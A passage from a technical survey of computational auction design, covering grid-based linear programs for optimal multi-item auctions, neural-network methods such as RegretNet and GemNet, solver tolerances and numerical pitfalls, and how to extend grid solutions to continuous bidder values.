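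With n bidders, the DSIC program needs these unknowns for each bidder at every type profile, and each item's allocation probabilities must sum to at most 1 over the bidders. If each bidder has T types and there are J items, the program has n(J + 1)T^n unknowns and n·T^n·(T − 1) incentive constraints. With two items and two bidders who have 400 types each, it has 960,000 unknowns and about 128 million incentive constraints.

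BIC takes much less computation because its incentive constraints involve only interim allocations and payments. The same two bidders need 319,200 such constraints. Liu and colleagues note that an optimal BIC mechanism can be found in time polynomial in the total number of types, using conditions like Border's instead of the list of profiles. But with several items, the best DSIC auction can earn less than the best BIC auction, even if bidders are risk-neutral.

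### Automated mechanism design

This approach goes back to *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2014, first published in 2002), where Conitzer and Sandholm propose that a computer design a new mechanism for each problem. The input is the agents, their possible types, the probabilities of those types and an objective, and the output is the best mechanism in which nobody gains by lying. Their agents choose among arbitrary outcomes, as in a vote, and make no payments.

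Designing a mechanism for one specific list of possible preferences can avoid impossibility theorems. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that with three or more outcomes, every voting rule except dictatorship is open to manipulation under some preferences. A mechanism built for a specific list only has to resist manipulation under the preferences on that list. However, the designer must solve a new problem whenever the list or the probabilities change.

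Conitzer and Sandholm show that finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-complete, even with two agents and the sum of their utilities as the objective, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. If the mechanism may use lotteries, the unknowns are the probabilities of each outcome at each profile. Expected utilities are linear in these probabilities, so the problem is a linear program.

A single-item auction always has a deterministic optimum, but with several items, lotteries can earn strictly more than any deterministic mechanism. If the mechanism must be deterministic, the seller has to add integer constraints, which make the problem hard again.

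### The standard test: two uniform values

The usual benchmark is one buyer whose values for two items are independent and uniform on [0,1]. Manelli and Vincent found the optimal mechanism in 2006. The buyer can buy either item for 2/3 or both for (4 − √2)/3 ≈ 0.862.

The Straight-Jacket Auction of Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias gives a short way to compute these prices. With J items, it prices a bundle of r items so that, if only those r items existed, the buyer would buy something with probability r/(J + 1). For one item out of two, this probability is 1/3, so the price is 2/3. For both items it is 2/3, so the buyer must leave empty-handed with probability 1/3. She does so when both values are below 2/3 and their sum is below the bundle price P:

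4/9 − (4/3 − P)²/2 = 1/3, which gives P = (4 − √2)/3.

The buyer takes a single item with probability 0.130 and both with probability 0.536. Revenue is (12 + 2√2)/27 ≈ 0.5492. Selling only the bundle earns almost as much, 0.5443 at the best price of √(2/3) ≈ 0.816. Selling the items separately at 1/2 each earns 0.5.

The optimal revenue therefore exceeds the revenue from the best bundle price by only 0.005, much less than the error of a coarse grid. The table shows the revenue of both kinds of menu when the grid values are the midpoints of m equal cells.

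| Grid values per item | Best bundle price alone | Best menu with single and bundle prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.608 | 0.632 |
| 10 | 0.576 | 0.590 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.569 |
| Continuous values | 0.544 | 0.549 |

On the two-value grid the menus earn the same revenue, and the formula of Liu and colleagues confirms that 0.750 is the optimum over all mechanisms. On the five-value grid the difference between their revenues is five times too large. Even with 20 values, the bundle alone seems to earn more than the true optimum. The linear program returns at least the figure in the last column because it can also use lotteries and unequal prices.

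The position of the grid values matters even more. With ten values, the best bundle price earns 0.512 if they are at the lower ends of the cells and 0.648 if they are at the upper ends.

*On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (Giannakopoulos and Hahn, 2026) bounds the error from rounding values down to multiples of 1/K, for arbitrary distributions on [0,1]. With two items, rounding changes the revenue from bundling by at most 2/K and the optimal revenue by at most 4/√K − 2/K. Guaranteeing an error below 0.005 would therefore take roughly 400 values per item for bundling and over 600,000 for the optimal revenue. For uniform values the error in the optimal revenue is much smaller than its bound, but a designer who relies on the guarantee alone cannot use a grid program to settle a question that depends on differences of 0.005.

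The prices from a grid are more reliable than its revenue. On a grid of 50 upper-end values per item, a menu with prices 0.68 and 0.88 earns 0.569, which agrees with the optimum that *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) computes for the same grid. With continuous values, this menu earns 0.5489, clearly more than selling only the bundle at any price and almost as much as the optimal menu.

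### Grid programs and neural networks

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) replaces the table of unknowns with two neural networks, one that computes the allocation from the bids and one that computes the payments. The method, RegretNet, raises average revenue on 640,000 sampled profiles while penalising regret, the most a bidder can gain by misreporting. It estimates regret by using gradient ascent to search for better bids. Each payment is a fraction of the bidder's reported value for what she gets, so participation holds exactly. Truthfulness holds only approximately.

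The linear program compared with the network covers two bidders and three items with uniform values. Its grid has five values per item, which gives 125 types per bidder, about 10⁵ unknowns and 4 million constraints.

| | Grid linear program | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 69 hours | about 9 hours |
| Revenue | 1.53 | 1.291 |
| Regret | 0.019 | below 0.001 |
| Average loss from taking part | 0.027 | 0 |

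No truthful auction can attain the revenue of 1.53. The linear program has no regret on its own grid, but Dütting and colleagues tested it on continuous values rounded to the nearest grid value. Bidders whose values round up may then pay more than their items are worth. The comparison is therefore mostly evidence about five-value grids. The running-time comparison is fair, though, because finer grids did not finish within a week, while RegretNet handled five bidders and ten items in under 13 hours. *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (2024) uses RegretNet for the same reason, to search for mechanisms that maximise bidders' surplus net of payments.

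Small regret can still distort revenue. On the benchmark with two uniform items, RegretNet earned 0.554, which is 0.004 more than the optimum Dütting and colleagues report. That excess is almost as large as the revenue difference between the optimal menu and the best bundle price.

Jiang and colleagues report a clearer case. Two bidders value each of two items at 3 with probability 0.3 and at 7 otherwise. The optimal auction sells an item only if someone values it at 7, and earns 2 · 7 · 0.91 = 12.74. RegretNet earned 12.81 with a regret of 0.0095, so its revenue was above the optimum by about seven times the regret. If a seller can overcharge each type slightly relative to the type below, the overcharges can add up along a chain of types, even though no bidder would gain much from any single lie.

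*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) removes regret altogether. Its networks produce a menu for each bidder that depends only on her rivals' bids, and she receives the entry she likes best, so she cannot gain by lying about her values. The difficulty is keeping the menus compatible, so that two bidders never choose the same item. Any revenue GemNet achieves is a lower bound on the optimum.

Jiang and colleagues compute upper bounds on the optimum. They train a network to output multipliers for the incentive constraints, in a form that guarantees every output gives a valid bound for the grid. For uniform values, they convert this into a bound for continuous values. Training took between a few seconds and ten hours on up to four graphics processors. The table shows results for two bidders and two items with uniform values on [0,1].

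| Method | Revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Separate auctions, reserve 1/2 | 0.833 | truthful |
| Best auction in an earlier parametric family | 0.862 | truthful |
| *GemNet* | 0.876 | truthful |
| RegretNet, run by Dütting and colleagues | 0.878 | regret below 0.001 |
| Upper bound by Jiang and colleagues | 0.892 | no DSIC auction earns more |
| RegretNet, run by Jiang and colleagues | 0.908 | regret 0.001 |
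| Linear program, ten values per item | 1.021 | optimal on its grid only |

GemNet is within 1.8% of the optimum. Jiang and colleagues conclude that RegretNet overstates the achievable revenue. The upper bound on revenue proves this for their own run of RegretNet, but it doesn't rule out the revenue of 0.878 from the original run. With three bidders, RegretNet earns 1.111 and GemNet 1.079. Both are below the bound of 1.120, so it doesn't rule out RegretNet's figure there either.

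The linear program was tractable for up to ten values per item, but not for twelve or more. Its optimal revenue is 1.5625 with two values, 1.2275 with four, 1.0574 with eight and 1.0212 with ten. The learned multipliers match these revenues to within about 0.2%, and give 0.908 on a grid of 50 values.

The excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the grid step, so a designer can extrapolate linearly to a step of zero. The line through the results for eight and ten values gives 0.876, the same as GemNet's revenue. The line through the results for four and eight values gives 0.887, so the exact agreement is partly luck. Still, both estimates lie below the upper bound and come from programs that an ordinary solver can finish.

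### Which optima have a formula, as of late 2026

For one buyer whose values are uniform on [0,1], the Straight-Jacket Auction is optimal for up to six items. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias conjecture that a deterministic mechanism is optimal for any number of items. Liu and colleagues list one result that holds for any number of items: selling only the full bundle is optimal if the values are independent and share an exponential distribution. But for some independent distributions, an optimal menu needs infinitely many entries even with two items.

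Thirumulanathan (2026) considers two items with independent values whose densities never decrease in *On Deterministic Optimal Mechanisms in a Two-Item Setting*. The optimal mechanism is deterministic if the lowest possible value of at least one item is high enough. If both lowest values are high, the seller should offer only the bundle. If just one is high, she should sell that item at its lowest possible value, so that everyone buys it, and price the other as if she were selling it alone.

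The same pattern holds in a three-item example where two values are uniform on [0,1] and the third is uniform on [c, c + 1] with c ≥ 3. The optimal mechanism sells the third item for c and the other two with the benchmark menu above, so it earns c + 0.549. Thirumulanathan conjectures that this reduction holds more generally.

Computation has also suggested formulas. *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design* (2025) studies a buyer who wants only one item. If the value of item j is at most v with probability v^(α_j), and A is the sum of the α_j, the optimal price for every item is (A + 1)^(−1/A). For two items with values uniform on [0, 1], this price is 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. For values uniform on [c, c + 1], numerical solutions suggested that charging the same price for every item is optimal exactly when c is below some threshold, and a proof followed.

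Jiang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that closed forms for several bidders still existed only for values with two possible levels. Those closed forms covered only special cases until Liu and colleagues found an explicit optimal DSIC auction for any number of bidders and items, when all values are drawn independently from the same two-point distribution. The auction uses no lotteries. Each item that at least one bidder values highly goes to one of those bidders. The items that every bidder values at the low level go together to the bidder with the most items that only she values highly, or stay unsold if that number is too small.

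Okada and Mikami solved a case with continuous values. Two bidders have values for two items, all independent and uniform on [c, c + 1]. If the seller must sell both items, the following auction is optimal for every c ≥ 0. Each bidder can buy one item for her rival's value of it plus 1/3, or both for her rival's total value. The bidders therefore split the items only when each values a different item over 1/3 more than her rival does. Otherwise the bidder with the higher total value gets both. Expected revenue is 2c + 637/810.

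At c = 0 this revenue is 0.786, less than the 0.833 from separate auctions with reserves, so a seller facing values on [0,1] should sometimes keep an item. For c ≥ 91/15, Okada and Mikami drop the must-sell condition and find the optimum by adding a reserve price for the bundle. At c = 91/15 the reserve adds about 0.00005 to a revenue of 12.92, too little to detect on any practical grid. No formula is known for the optimum with two bidders, two items and values on [0,1].

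General formulas are unlikely, since Liu and colleagues prove that computing the exact optimum for independent, identically distributed values is #P-hard, that is, at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. When the number of possible values is part of the input, this holds for one buyer with many items and, under DSIC, also for two items with many bidders. The program has polynomial size if any two of the numbers of bidders, items and values are fixed.

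Simple auctions provide a check on the program where no formula exists. For one buyer with independent values, Giannakopoulos and Hahn prove that the optimal revenue is at most 2.5 times the higher of the revenues from selling the items separately and selling only the full bundle, and they give an example in which it is 2.19 times as large. For two items with the same distribution, the optimal revenue is at most 1.2785 times the revenue from selling separately. These limits also apply to grid distributions, so a program for independent values that returns revenue above them contains an error.

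## Solving the program and reading the solver's answer

A solver uses rounded arithmetic and stops when its answer is close enough to feasible and optimal. How close depends on the method, so the right choice of solver depends on the program and its purpose.

### Choosing a solver

The simplex method, which solves linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the feasible set until no neighbouring corner is better. Its answer is therefore a corner, which for the one-item revenue program under DSIC is an auction without lotteries. The method can also restart from its last corner after a small change to the program. This helps a designer who starts with a few incentive constraints and adds those that the solution violates.

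An interior-point method moves through the interior of the feasible set. It keeps the product of each constraint's slack and multiplier close to a common number, which it drives to zero. It also handles quadratic and second-order-cone programs and returns accurate multipliers, so it suits both the variance program and the convex-cost program. If there are several optima, it ends up somewhere in the middle of them. For example, when two identical bidders tie, a simplex solver gives the item to one of them, while an interior-point solver splits it. A procedure called crossover turns the interior solution into a corner solution.

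First-order methods, such as the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), mostly multiply the constraint matrix by vectors, which graphics processors do quickly. The 128-million-constraint DSIC program for two bidders and two items has about 770 million nonzero coefficients, which take up roughly 9 gigabytes. That fits on one large graphics processor. An interior-point method would probably need far more memory because it also has to factorise a matrix.

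First-order methods are less precise. Rothberg (2026), in *Hybridizing PDHG and Interior-Point Methods*, compared PDHG, a first-order method, with other methods on 43 standard linear programs, using the solver made by his employer, Gurobi. PDHG ran on a graphics processor and the other methods on an ordinary processor. The violation is the largest error in any constraint of the program or its dual, or in the objective. Both columns are geometric means.

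| Method | Relative time | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| PDHG, tolerance 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 | 5·10⁻² |
| PDHG, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | 2.29 | 3·10⁻⁴ |
| PDHG, tolerance 10⁻⁸ | 3.56 | 1·10⁻⁵ |
| PDHG, tolerance 10⁻⁶, then crossover | 2.84 | 1·10⁻¹⁰ |
| Interior point | 1.16 | 1·10⁻⁸ |

Quadratic programs show a similar pattern. *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (Baicev, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a new first-order mode of the open-source solver OSQP. On 138 mostly small quadratic programs, the new mode took 0.76 seconds on average at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 5.48 seconds at 10⁻⁸, while the interior-point method of the solver cuOpt took 0.58 and 0.61 seconds. On a set with many large, sparse programs, the new mode was the fastest solver tested at both tolerances.

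An interior-point solver is the natural choice for programs of moderate size. *H-PDLP* (2026) reports that, of 383 linear programs run without any preliminary simplification, the commercial solver MOSEK solved 382, Gurobi's dual simplex method 366 and the open-source HiGHS 353. *Clarabel* (2024) describes a free interior-point solver that handles quadratic and second-order-cone programs and comes with the modelling package CVXPY.

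The precision a designer needs depends on the quantity she wants to measure. In the two-item variance example, the second moment is about 0.25 but the variance is below 0.002. PDHG solvers typically accept a gap between the primal and dual objectives of ε(1 + |primal| + |dual|). For ε = 10⁻⁴, this is 0.00015 here, or 8% of the variance. If the designer instead minimises the average of (R − 1/2)², which is the variance itself, and multiplies it by 1,000, the same tolerance allows an error of 0.03%.

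First-order methods are attractive when the designer has to solve many similar programs, for example to find the best reserve price for a risk-averse seller. In the variance program, a new reserve changes only the interim payments and the upper bounds on payments, not the two matrices. Baicev and colleagues solve such families of programs as one batch, starting each program from an earlier solution. In a test with 19,200 portfolio problems, this was about 70 times faster than the best interior-point solver at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and at least nine times faster at 10⁻⁸.

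### Sorting identical bidders

With three bidders and 20 grid values each, there are 8,000 profiles, so the variance program has 24,000 payments. If the bidders are identical, most of these are copies. The profile (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and its five rearrangements differ only in which bidder has which value, so the program needs only the sorted version. This leaves 22·21·20/6 = 1,540 profiles. A bidder's payment depends on her own value and the unordered pair of her rivals' values, so there are 20·210 = 4,200 payments. In a one-item auction where losers pay nothing, one payment per sorted profile is enough.

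The objective weights each sorted profile by the number of profiles it stands for, which is six if its three values differ, three if exactly two are equal, and one if all three are equal. These weights add up to 8,000.

Sorting does not change the optimal objective, for the same reason as in the convex-cost program. Averaging an optimal rule over all six orders of the bidders' names leaves expected revenue unchanged and cannot increase a convex objective such as the variance. So the average is also optimal, and it treats the bidders alike. *Robust Mechanisms Under Common Valuation* (2016) gives this average for allocations and payments.

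The argument also covers approximate solutions. *Benefits of Permutation-Equivariance in Auction Mechanisms* (2022) proves that averaging over bidders keeps expected revenue the same and does not raise ex post regret (regret when a bidder knows her rivals' reports). A bidder's gain from any one lie against the averaged rule is the average of her gains from that lie against the separate rules, and she would gain at least as much from her best lie against each separate rule. However, averaging turns a rule that gives every tie to bidder 1 into a lottery, so a seller who insists on a deterministic auction cannot use this method.

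With two grid values, ten bidders have 1,024 profiles. If the bidders are identical, only the number of high bidders matters, so sorting reduces these to 11. The bidders in Greenwald and colleagues' work were identical, so sorting would probably have removed much of the slowdown they had with CPLEX.

Items can be interchangeable too. *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (2011) uses both kinds of symmetry, and *Approximation Schemes for a Unit-Demand Buyer with Independent Items via Symmetries* (2019) notes that the linear program needs only one type from each class of equivalent types. For one buyer with two identically distributed items and 20 values each, this reduces the number of types from 400 to 210.

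The number of incentive constraints also falls. Suppose the mechanism treats the items alike and a buyer has values a > b for items 1 and 2. If a sorted report gives her the items with probabilities x_1 and x_2, swapping the two reported values changes her utility by −(a − b)(x_1 − x_2), so the swap does not help her when x_1 ≥ x_2. If the program imposes this condition on every sorted type, it needs only the constraints that stop one sorted type from reporting another. There are 210·209 = 43,890 of these, instead of 159,600.

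### Tiny probabilities and awkward units

Suppose values are exponentially distributed with mean 1 and the grid has cells of width 0.5. The cell from 20 to 20.5 has a probability of 8·10⁻¹⁰. Code that loops over full profiles often writes the equality for the interim payment as

Σ_w f_i(v_i) f(w) P_i(v_i, w) = f_i(v_i) z_i(v_i),

which is correct on paper. But Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* explains that its solver accepts a violation of 10⁻⁶ in any constraint by default, however small the numbers in it. Divided by 8·10⁻¹⁰, this allows an error of about 1,200 in the interim payment, so a bidder in this cell can pay anything within her bounds. The typical symptom is a payment curve that rises smoothly and then becomes erratic at high values, although the solver reports an optimal solution.

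Dividing the constraint by f_i(v_i) fixes this problem. The same applies to incentive constraints weighted by a probability. Gurobi also treats coefficients below 10⁻¹³ as zero, so the undivided equality omits the payment at the profile where two bidders are both in this cell, which has probability 7·10⁻¹⁹.

Even after the division, payments at rare profiles barely affect the objective, so the solver may stop before it has corrected them. The simplest solution is to avoid grid cells with very low probability. For the exponential distribution, values above 15 contribute only 0.004% of the average squared value, so a single cell can hold all of them.

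Units matter for the same reason. If bidders for a radio licence have values in the billions of dollars, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ dollars requires about as many digits as double-precision arithmetic has, and squared payments reach 10¹⁸. The designer should work in billions of dollars instead. Gurobi shows the effect of bad scaling by multiplying the columns of a test program by random factors, which should not change the optimum. With factors of up to 10⁷, the solver still found the optimal value but warned of a constraint violation of 839,220. With factors of up to 10⁸, it reported that the program was infeasible or unbounded.

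A very fine grid also causes numerical difficulties for a solver. MOSEK's *Practical optimization* warns that when a model discretises a continuous process, its constraints become nearly dependent as the steps get smaller. For two uniform bidders and m grid values, the band that limits each step in the interim payment has a width of 1/m². The width is 10⁻⁴ with 100 grid values and 10⁻⁶ with 1,000. The second width equals the solver's tolerance, so the solver cannot distinguish the top of the band from the bottom. On such grids the designer should replace the payment unknowns with the payment formula and drop their constraints.

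### The square root at zero

With the payment cost c(p) = p², the designer could remove the payments from the program and maximise Σ_k f_k √C_k, where C_k is the felt cost of type k. But the slope of √C, 1/(2√C), grows without limit as C approaches zero, and low types often have C_k close to zero because they receive little or nothing. A general nonlinear solver that relies on slopes may then stall or stop with a division error.

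Keeping the payment h_k as an unknown, with the cone constraint h_k² ≤ C_k described earlier, avoids this problem. MOSEK's *Conic Quadratic Optimization* defines the rotated quadratic cone, which in three dimensions contains the points (a, b, h) with 2ab ≥ h² and nonnegative a and b. The constraint is therefore equivalent to (C_k, 1/2, h_k) lying in this cone, and the solver never computes the slope of a square root. According to YALMIP's *Working with square roots*, this modelling tool makes the conversion automatically if the program maximises a square root written as "sqrt". The command "sqrtm" sends the problem to a general nonlinear solver.

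The cone form is still sensitive to errors near zero. If C_k = 0 and the solver lets h_k² exceed C_k by 10⁻⁶, the reported payment is 0.001. With 30 bidders, half of whom should pay nothing on average, this adds 0.015 to revenue. The designer should therefore recompute h_k = √C_k after solving. Greenwald and colleagues prove a similar bound for rounding the allocation to multiples of Δ, which changes a bidder's felt cost by order Δ but may change her average payment by order √Δ.

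Higher powers make this worse. Imitating a budget with c(p) = p¹⁰⁰ requires the constraint h ≤ C^0.01, and C^0.01 is about 0.5 even when C is 10⁻³⁰. MOSEK warns against such small exponents because a solver cannot distinguish 10⁻³⁰ from zero. The linear program with an explicit budget avoids this problem.

### Jagged and lopsided payments

Under BIC, the revenue program depends on payments only through their averages, so many payment rules are optimal. Suppose two bidders have values on the ten-value uniform grid, and a bidder with value 0.55 has to pay 0.151 on average. She could pay 0.275 whenever she wins. A simplex solver, which stops at a corner, might instead charge her 0.55 against two of the rival's values, 0.41 against a third and nothing against the others. This rule is also optimal, but it would be hard to explain to bidders, and another solver will probably return a different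 pattern.

The designer can fix this by solving the program twice. The first run finds the optimal value. The second adds a constraint that keeps the objective within a small margin of that value, and minimises something else, such as the average squared payment. For a given allocation and given interim payments, only one payment rule minimises this average. That rule must treat identical bidders alike, because otherwise swapping their names would give a second minimiser. In the example, the bidder pays 0.275 every time she wins, provided the program treats the two results of a coin toss as separate profiles.

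The margin matters because an exact equality leaves an interior-point method no interior to move through. Maximising the single objective M·(revenue) − (squared payments) with a huge M also works badly, and Gurobi and MOSEK both advise against such multipliers, because rounding errors in the large term swamp the small one. Gurobi can instead optimise several objectives in order of priority.

Total revenue R(v) is the same in every optimum of the variance program, so a second run can fix R(v) at each profile and minimise the sum of the squared individual payments. This determines how two winners divide the total. Fixing R(v) is easier than keeping the first objective near its optimum, which would require a quadratic constraint because that objective is quadratic.

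These new equalities also need a small margin. The interim payments already determine average revenue, and the equalities for R(v) determine it again, so rounding can make the constraints inconsistent. MOSEK's *Addressing numerical issues* gives an example in which four equalities add up to 0 = ε, which is impossible unless ε is zero.

### How small violations add up to profitable lies

If the solver's answer violates each neighbouring incentive constraint by ε, the violations add up along the chain of types, so with 100 grid values a bidder at one end of the grid can gain 99ε by reporting the value at the other end. This gain is about 10⁻⁴ for a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and about 0.01 for a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which is substantial when values lie between 0 and 1. Solvers also simplify and rescale a program before solving it, and Rothberg notes that undoing these steps almost always enlarges the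 violations.

For a single item, the designer can keep the solver's allocation and discard its payments. She computes the interim allocation x_k and checks that it never falls as the value rises. If it falls over some stretch of values, she replaces it there with its probability-weighted average. The seller can implement this by treating any report in the stretch as a random draw from it, which leaves the distribution of reports unchanged. The payment formula then gives new payments that satisfy the incentive constraints up to rounding error. According to Greenwald and colleagues, an error of Δ in the allocation changes type k's felt cost by at most (2v_k − v_1)Δ, so the new payments stay close to the optimal ones unless the payment cost makes them sensitive near zero. Reported revenue should be computed from these new payments.

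Regret on the grid is the largest value of

[v_k x_r − z_r] − [v_k x_k − z_k]

over all true values v_k and reports v_r. Under DSIC the designer has to compute it for each w. With a convex payment cost, the felt cost takes the place of z. If regret is still visible after the payments have been recomputed, the code probably contains an error. Bidders whose values lie between grid points need a separate treatment.

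With several items, there is no payment formula. For one buyer, the seller can turn the solver's output into a menu of allocations and prices, add the option of buying nothing, and let the buyer choose. The buyer reports no values and so cannot lie, but a buyer who is nearly indifferent between two entries might switch to a much cheaper one. Reducing all prices by a small fraction δ limits the lost revenue, because more expensive entries get larger discounts.

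Suppose the regret is ε and the seller discounts every price by a fraction δ. A buyer who switches from an entry with original price p to one with original price q loses δ(p − q) of discount and gains at most ε at the original prices. She therefore switches only if p − q ≤ ε/δ, so revenue falls by at most ε/δ plus a fraction δ of the original revenue. For the benchmark with two uniform items, ε = 10⁻⁸ and δ = 10⁻⁴ give a loss below 0.0002, far less than the 0.005 difference in revenue between the optimal menu and the best bundle price. With ε = 10⁻⁴, even the best choice of δ only bounds the loss at about 0.015, which is too large to distinguish the two revenues.

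### Checking the answer

A designer can run five checks before using a computed auction:

- **Feasibility residuals.** She inserts the solution into the original constraints and records the largest violation. With default settings it is typically about 10⁻¹⁰ for simplex, 10⁻⁸ for interior-point methods and 10⁻⁴ for PDHG, as Rothberg reports in *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms* (2026). Much larger violations suggest bad scaling.
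- **Duality gap.** The primal and dual objective values should differ by much less than the effect she wants to measure. If she requires a deterministic auction for several items, the program has integer constraints, and Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* warns that there is no simple way to check that such a solution is optimal.
- **Monotone allocation.** With one item, x_k should never fall as k rises, except with the risk-averse bidders whom Fu and colleagues study.
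- **Largest regret.** She computes it over all lies, including those that the program left out as redundant.
- **A second solver.** It should use a different method, for example simplex after an interior-point run. She should compare objective values and, in the variance program, total revenue at each profile. MOSEK also suggests changing the data slightly, solving the dual form and switching off the preliminary simplification. If any of these changes the optimal value noticeably, the program is numerically fragile. Two solvers will agree on a program that contains a wrong constraint, however, so their agreement does not validate the model.

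## From the grid to an auction for every value

The programs so far rule out profitable lies only for bidders whose values are on the grid. With a continuous distribution, almost no bidder has such a value. The seller needs a rule for values off the grid, and she needs to know how much revenue it brings in, because the solver calculates revenue only for grid values.

### Cut-offs between neighbouring reports

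Suppose the auction accepts only grid values as reports. A bidder with any value v prefers reporting v_k to reporting v_(k−1) if v(x_k − x_(k−1)) is at least z_k − z_(k−1), that is, if v is at least

t_k = (z_k − z_(k−1))/(x_k − x_(k−1)).

The payment band restricts t_k to lie between v_(k−1) and v_k, so choosing a point in the band sets the cut-off t_k. At the top of the band, t_k = v_k and bidders round their values down. At the bottom they round up, and at the midpoint they round to the nearest grid value. The cut-offs rise with k, so a bidder whose value lies between t_k and t_(k+1) does best by reporting v_k out of all the grid values.

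Hart and Nisan (2026), in *Extending Mechanisms*, give an example with one buyer and the grid values 0, 20 and 30. These types get the item with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 and pay 0, 5 and 18. If the seller offers only these options, a buyer switches to the half chance at value 5/(1/2) = 10 and to the certain item at value 13/(1/2) = 26. The seller could also offer a 70% chance of the item for 9. Types 20 and 30 are indifferent to this offer, but every buyer with a value between them prefers it. A buyer with value 25 then pays 9 instead of 5, and one with value 28 pays 9 instead of 18. The same grid rule therefore has several truthful extensions with different revenues. Hart and Nisan prove that a revenue-maximising rule for one item and one buyer has only one extension, in which every buyer with a value between the neighbouring grid values v_k and v_(k+1) gets the outcome of v_k.

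With several bidders, the rivals' rounding matters too. The program computes x_k on the assumption that each rival reports v_j with probability f_j. Real rivals do so only if the cut-offs are the edges of the cells. Each edge lies between two neighbouring grid values, so payments with these cut-offs are always in the band. If e_k is the lower edge of cell k, they are

z_k = e_k x_k − [(e_2 − e_1)x_1 + ... + (e_k − e_(k−1))x_(k−1)],

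the top-of-band formula with lower edges in place of grid values. The designer can keep the solver's allocation and recompute the payments this way. The resulting auction satisfies BIC and interim IR for every value. For ex post IR, the variance program should also cap a winner's payment at the lower edge of her cell, because her true value may be that low.

DSIC requires the cut-offs to be the same whatever the rivals report. The second-price auction with coin tosses at ties is DSIC on a grid where 0.45 and 0.55 are adjacent points, but a bidder with value 0.50 has no report that is always best. Against a report of 0.45 she does best by reporting 0.55, which wins outright and gains her 0.05, while against a report of 0.55 she does best by reporting 0.45 and losing. Lundy and Fu report that Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg proved in 2015 that when values are single numbers, restricting bidders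 to grid reports turns any rule that is DSIC on the grid into one that is DSIC for all values. The example shows that this requires suitable payments, such as top-of-band payments or payments with the cell edges as cut-offs at every profile.

### The two-bidder example, completed

Take two bidders with uniform values on [0,1] and m equal cells, with the higher cell winning and a coin toss settling ties. The lower edges are 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on, and the formula gives z_k = k(k−1)/(2m²). The lowest cell pays nothing, because it includes bidders with a value of 0. Expected revenue is

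(1/3)(1 − 1/m²),

or 0.33 for ten cells. For the same allocation with grid values at the midpoints, the solver reports 0.38, the revenue at the top of the band.

The seller can collect these payments with a DSIC rule in which the winner pays the midpoint of the loser's cell, or the lower edge if both bidders are in the same cell. This is the second-price auction on the grid with a lower price at ties, so it earns 0.33 instead of 0.335.

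A seller who wants the least revenue variance uses a first-price auction with ten permitted bids. A bidder in cell k bids k(k−1)/(m(2k−1)) with m = 10, so the bids are 0, 0.067, 0.120 and up to 0.474. The variance of revenue is 0.0142, close to the 0.0139 of the continuous first-price auction.

The rule behind the 0.38 figure still works with real bidders if the seller charges the DSIC version of its payments. But bidders round down, and many therefore report a lower value than was assumed in the grid program. The table shows the effect for ten cells.

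| Position of grid values | Revenue on the grid | Revenue from real bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Lower ends of cells | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| Midpoints | 0.380 | 0.333 |
| Upper ends | 0.430 | 0.339 |

The last column differs between rows only because bidders below the lowest grid value stay out. That value acts as a reserve price of 0, 0.05 or 0.1, and a small reserve raises revenue here. When the grid values are at the lower ends of their cells, the solver's figure equals the auction's actual revenue, because the top of the band then coincides with the cell edges. This holds for any single-item revenue program.

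The method also works when payments have a convex cost, with felt costs in place of payments. If c(p) = p² and the higher cell wins, a bidder in cell k has a felt cost of k(k−1)/(2m²) and pays the square root of that cost. With ten cells, the auction earns 0.696, compared with 0.707 in the continuous auction. Top-of-band payments on the midpoint grid would give a computed revenue of 0.767.

### Extrapolating from two grids

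On the midpoint grid, top-of-band revenue exceeds 1/3 by about 1/(2m), so halving the step roughly halves the excess. Revenue is 0.38 with ten values and 0.3575 with twenty. Doubling the second figure and subtracting the first cancels the main error:

2 × 0.3575 − 0.38 = 0.335.

The remaining error is 1/(6m²), where m is the size of the coarser grid. With 20 and 40 values the estimate is 0.3338.

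Extrapolation also works for the revenue-maximising auction. The optimum on the midpoint grid is 0.4525 with ten values and 0.435 with twenty, which gives an estimate of 0.4175, close to the true optimum of 5/12, or about 0.4167. Extrapolating from five and ten values gives 0.421, which is less accurate, partly because the best reserve of 1/2 is a grid value on the five-value grid but a cell edge on the ten-value grid.

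An extrapolated figure is an estimate, and here it is slightly too high each time. To claim that an auction earns a certain amount, the designer has to compute the revenue of an auction that is truthful for all values, such as the one that earns 0.33.

### One buyer and several items

With several items, types have no simple order, so there is no list of cut-offs. For one buyer, the seller can instead offer the menu built from the solver's output, which is also truthful for values off the grid.

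Even if the grid solution is the only optimum, it doesn't determine the rest of the menu. In another example from Hart and Nisan, the grid has only the types (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the seller gets all the surplus by selling both items to (1, 1) for 2. She could extend this rule to other values by selling only the bundle for 2, or by selling each item for 1. A buyer with values 1.5 and 0.2 pays nothing under bundling, and a buyer with values 1.8 and 0.9 pays 2. Both pay 1 under separate prices.

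A bigger problem is that many grid types are indifferent between two entries, and the solver has them take the more expensive one. Suppose one buyer has two independent uniform values, and the solver uses ten midpoints per item. If only the bundle is sold, 0.9 is one of the two best prices on this grid. It appears to earn 0.576, because 64% of the types have a total value of at least 0.9, including 9% who are indifferent because their total is exactly 0.9. With continuous values, only 59.5% of buyers value the bundle at 0.9 or more, and revenue is 0.536. Cutting the price by 10% to 0.81 raises the share who buy to 67.2% and revenue to 0.544, almost the most that any bundle price can earn.

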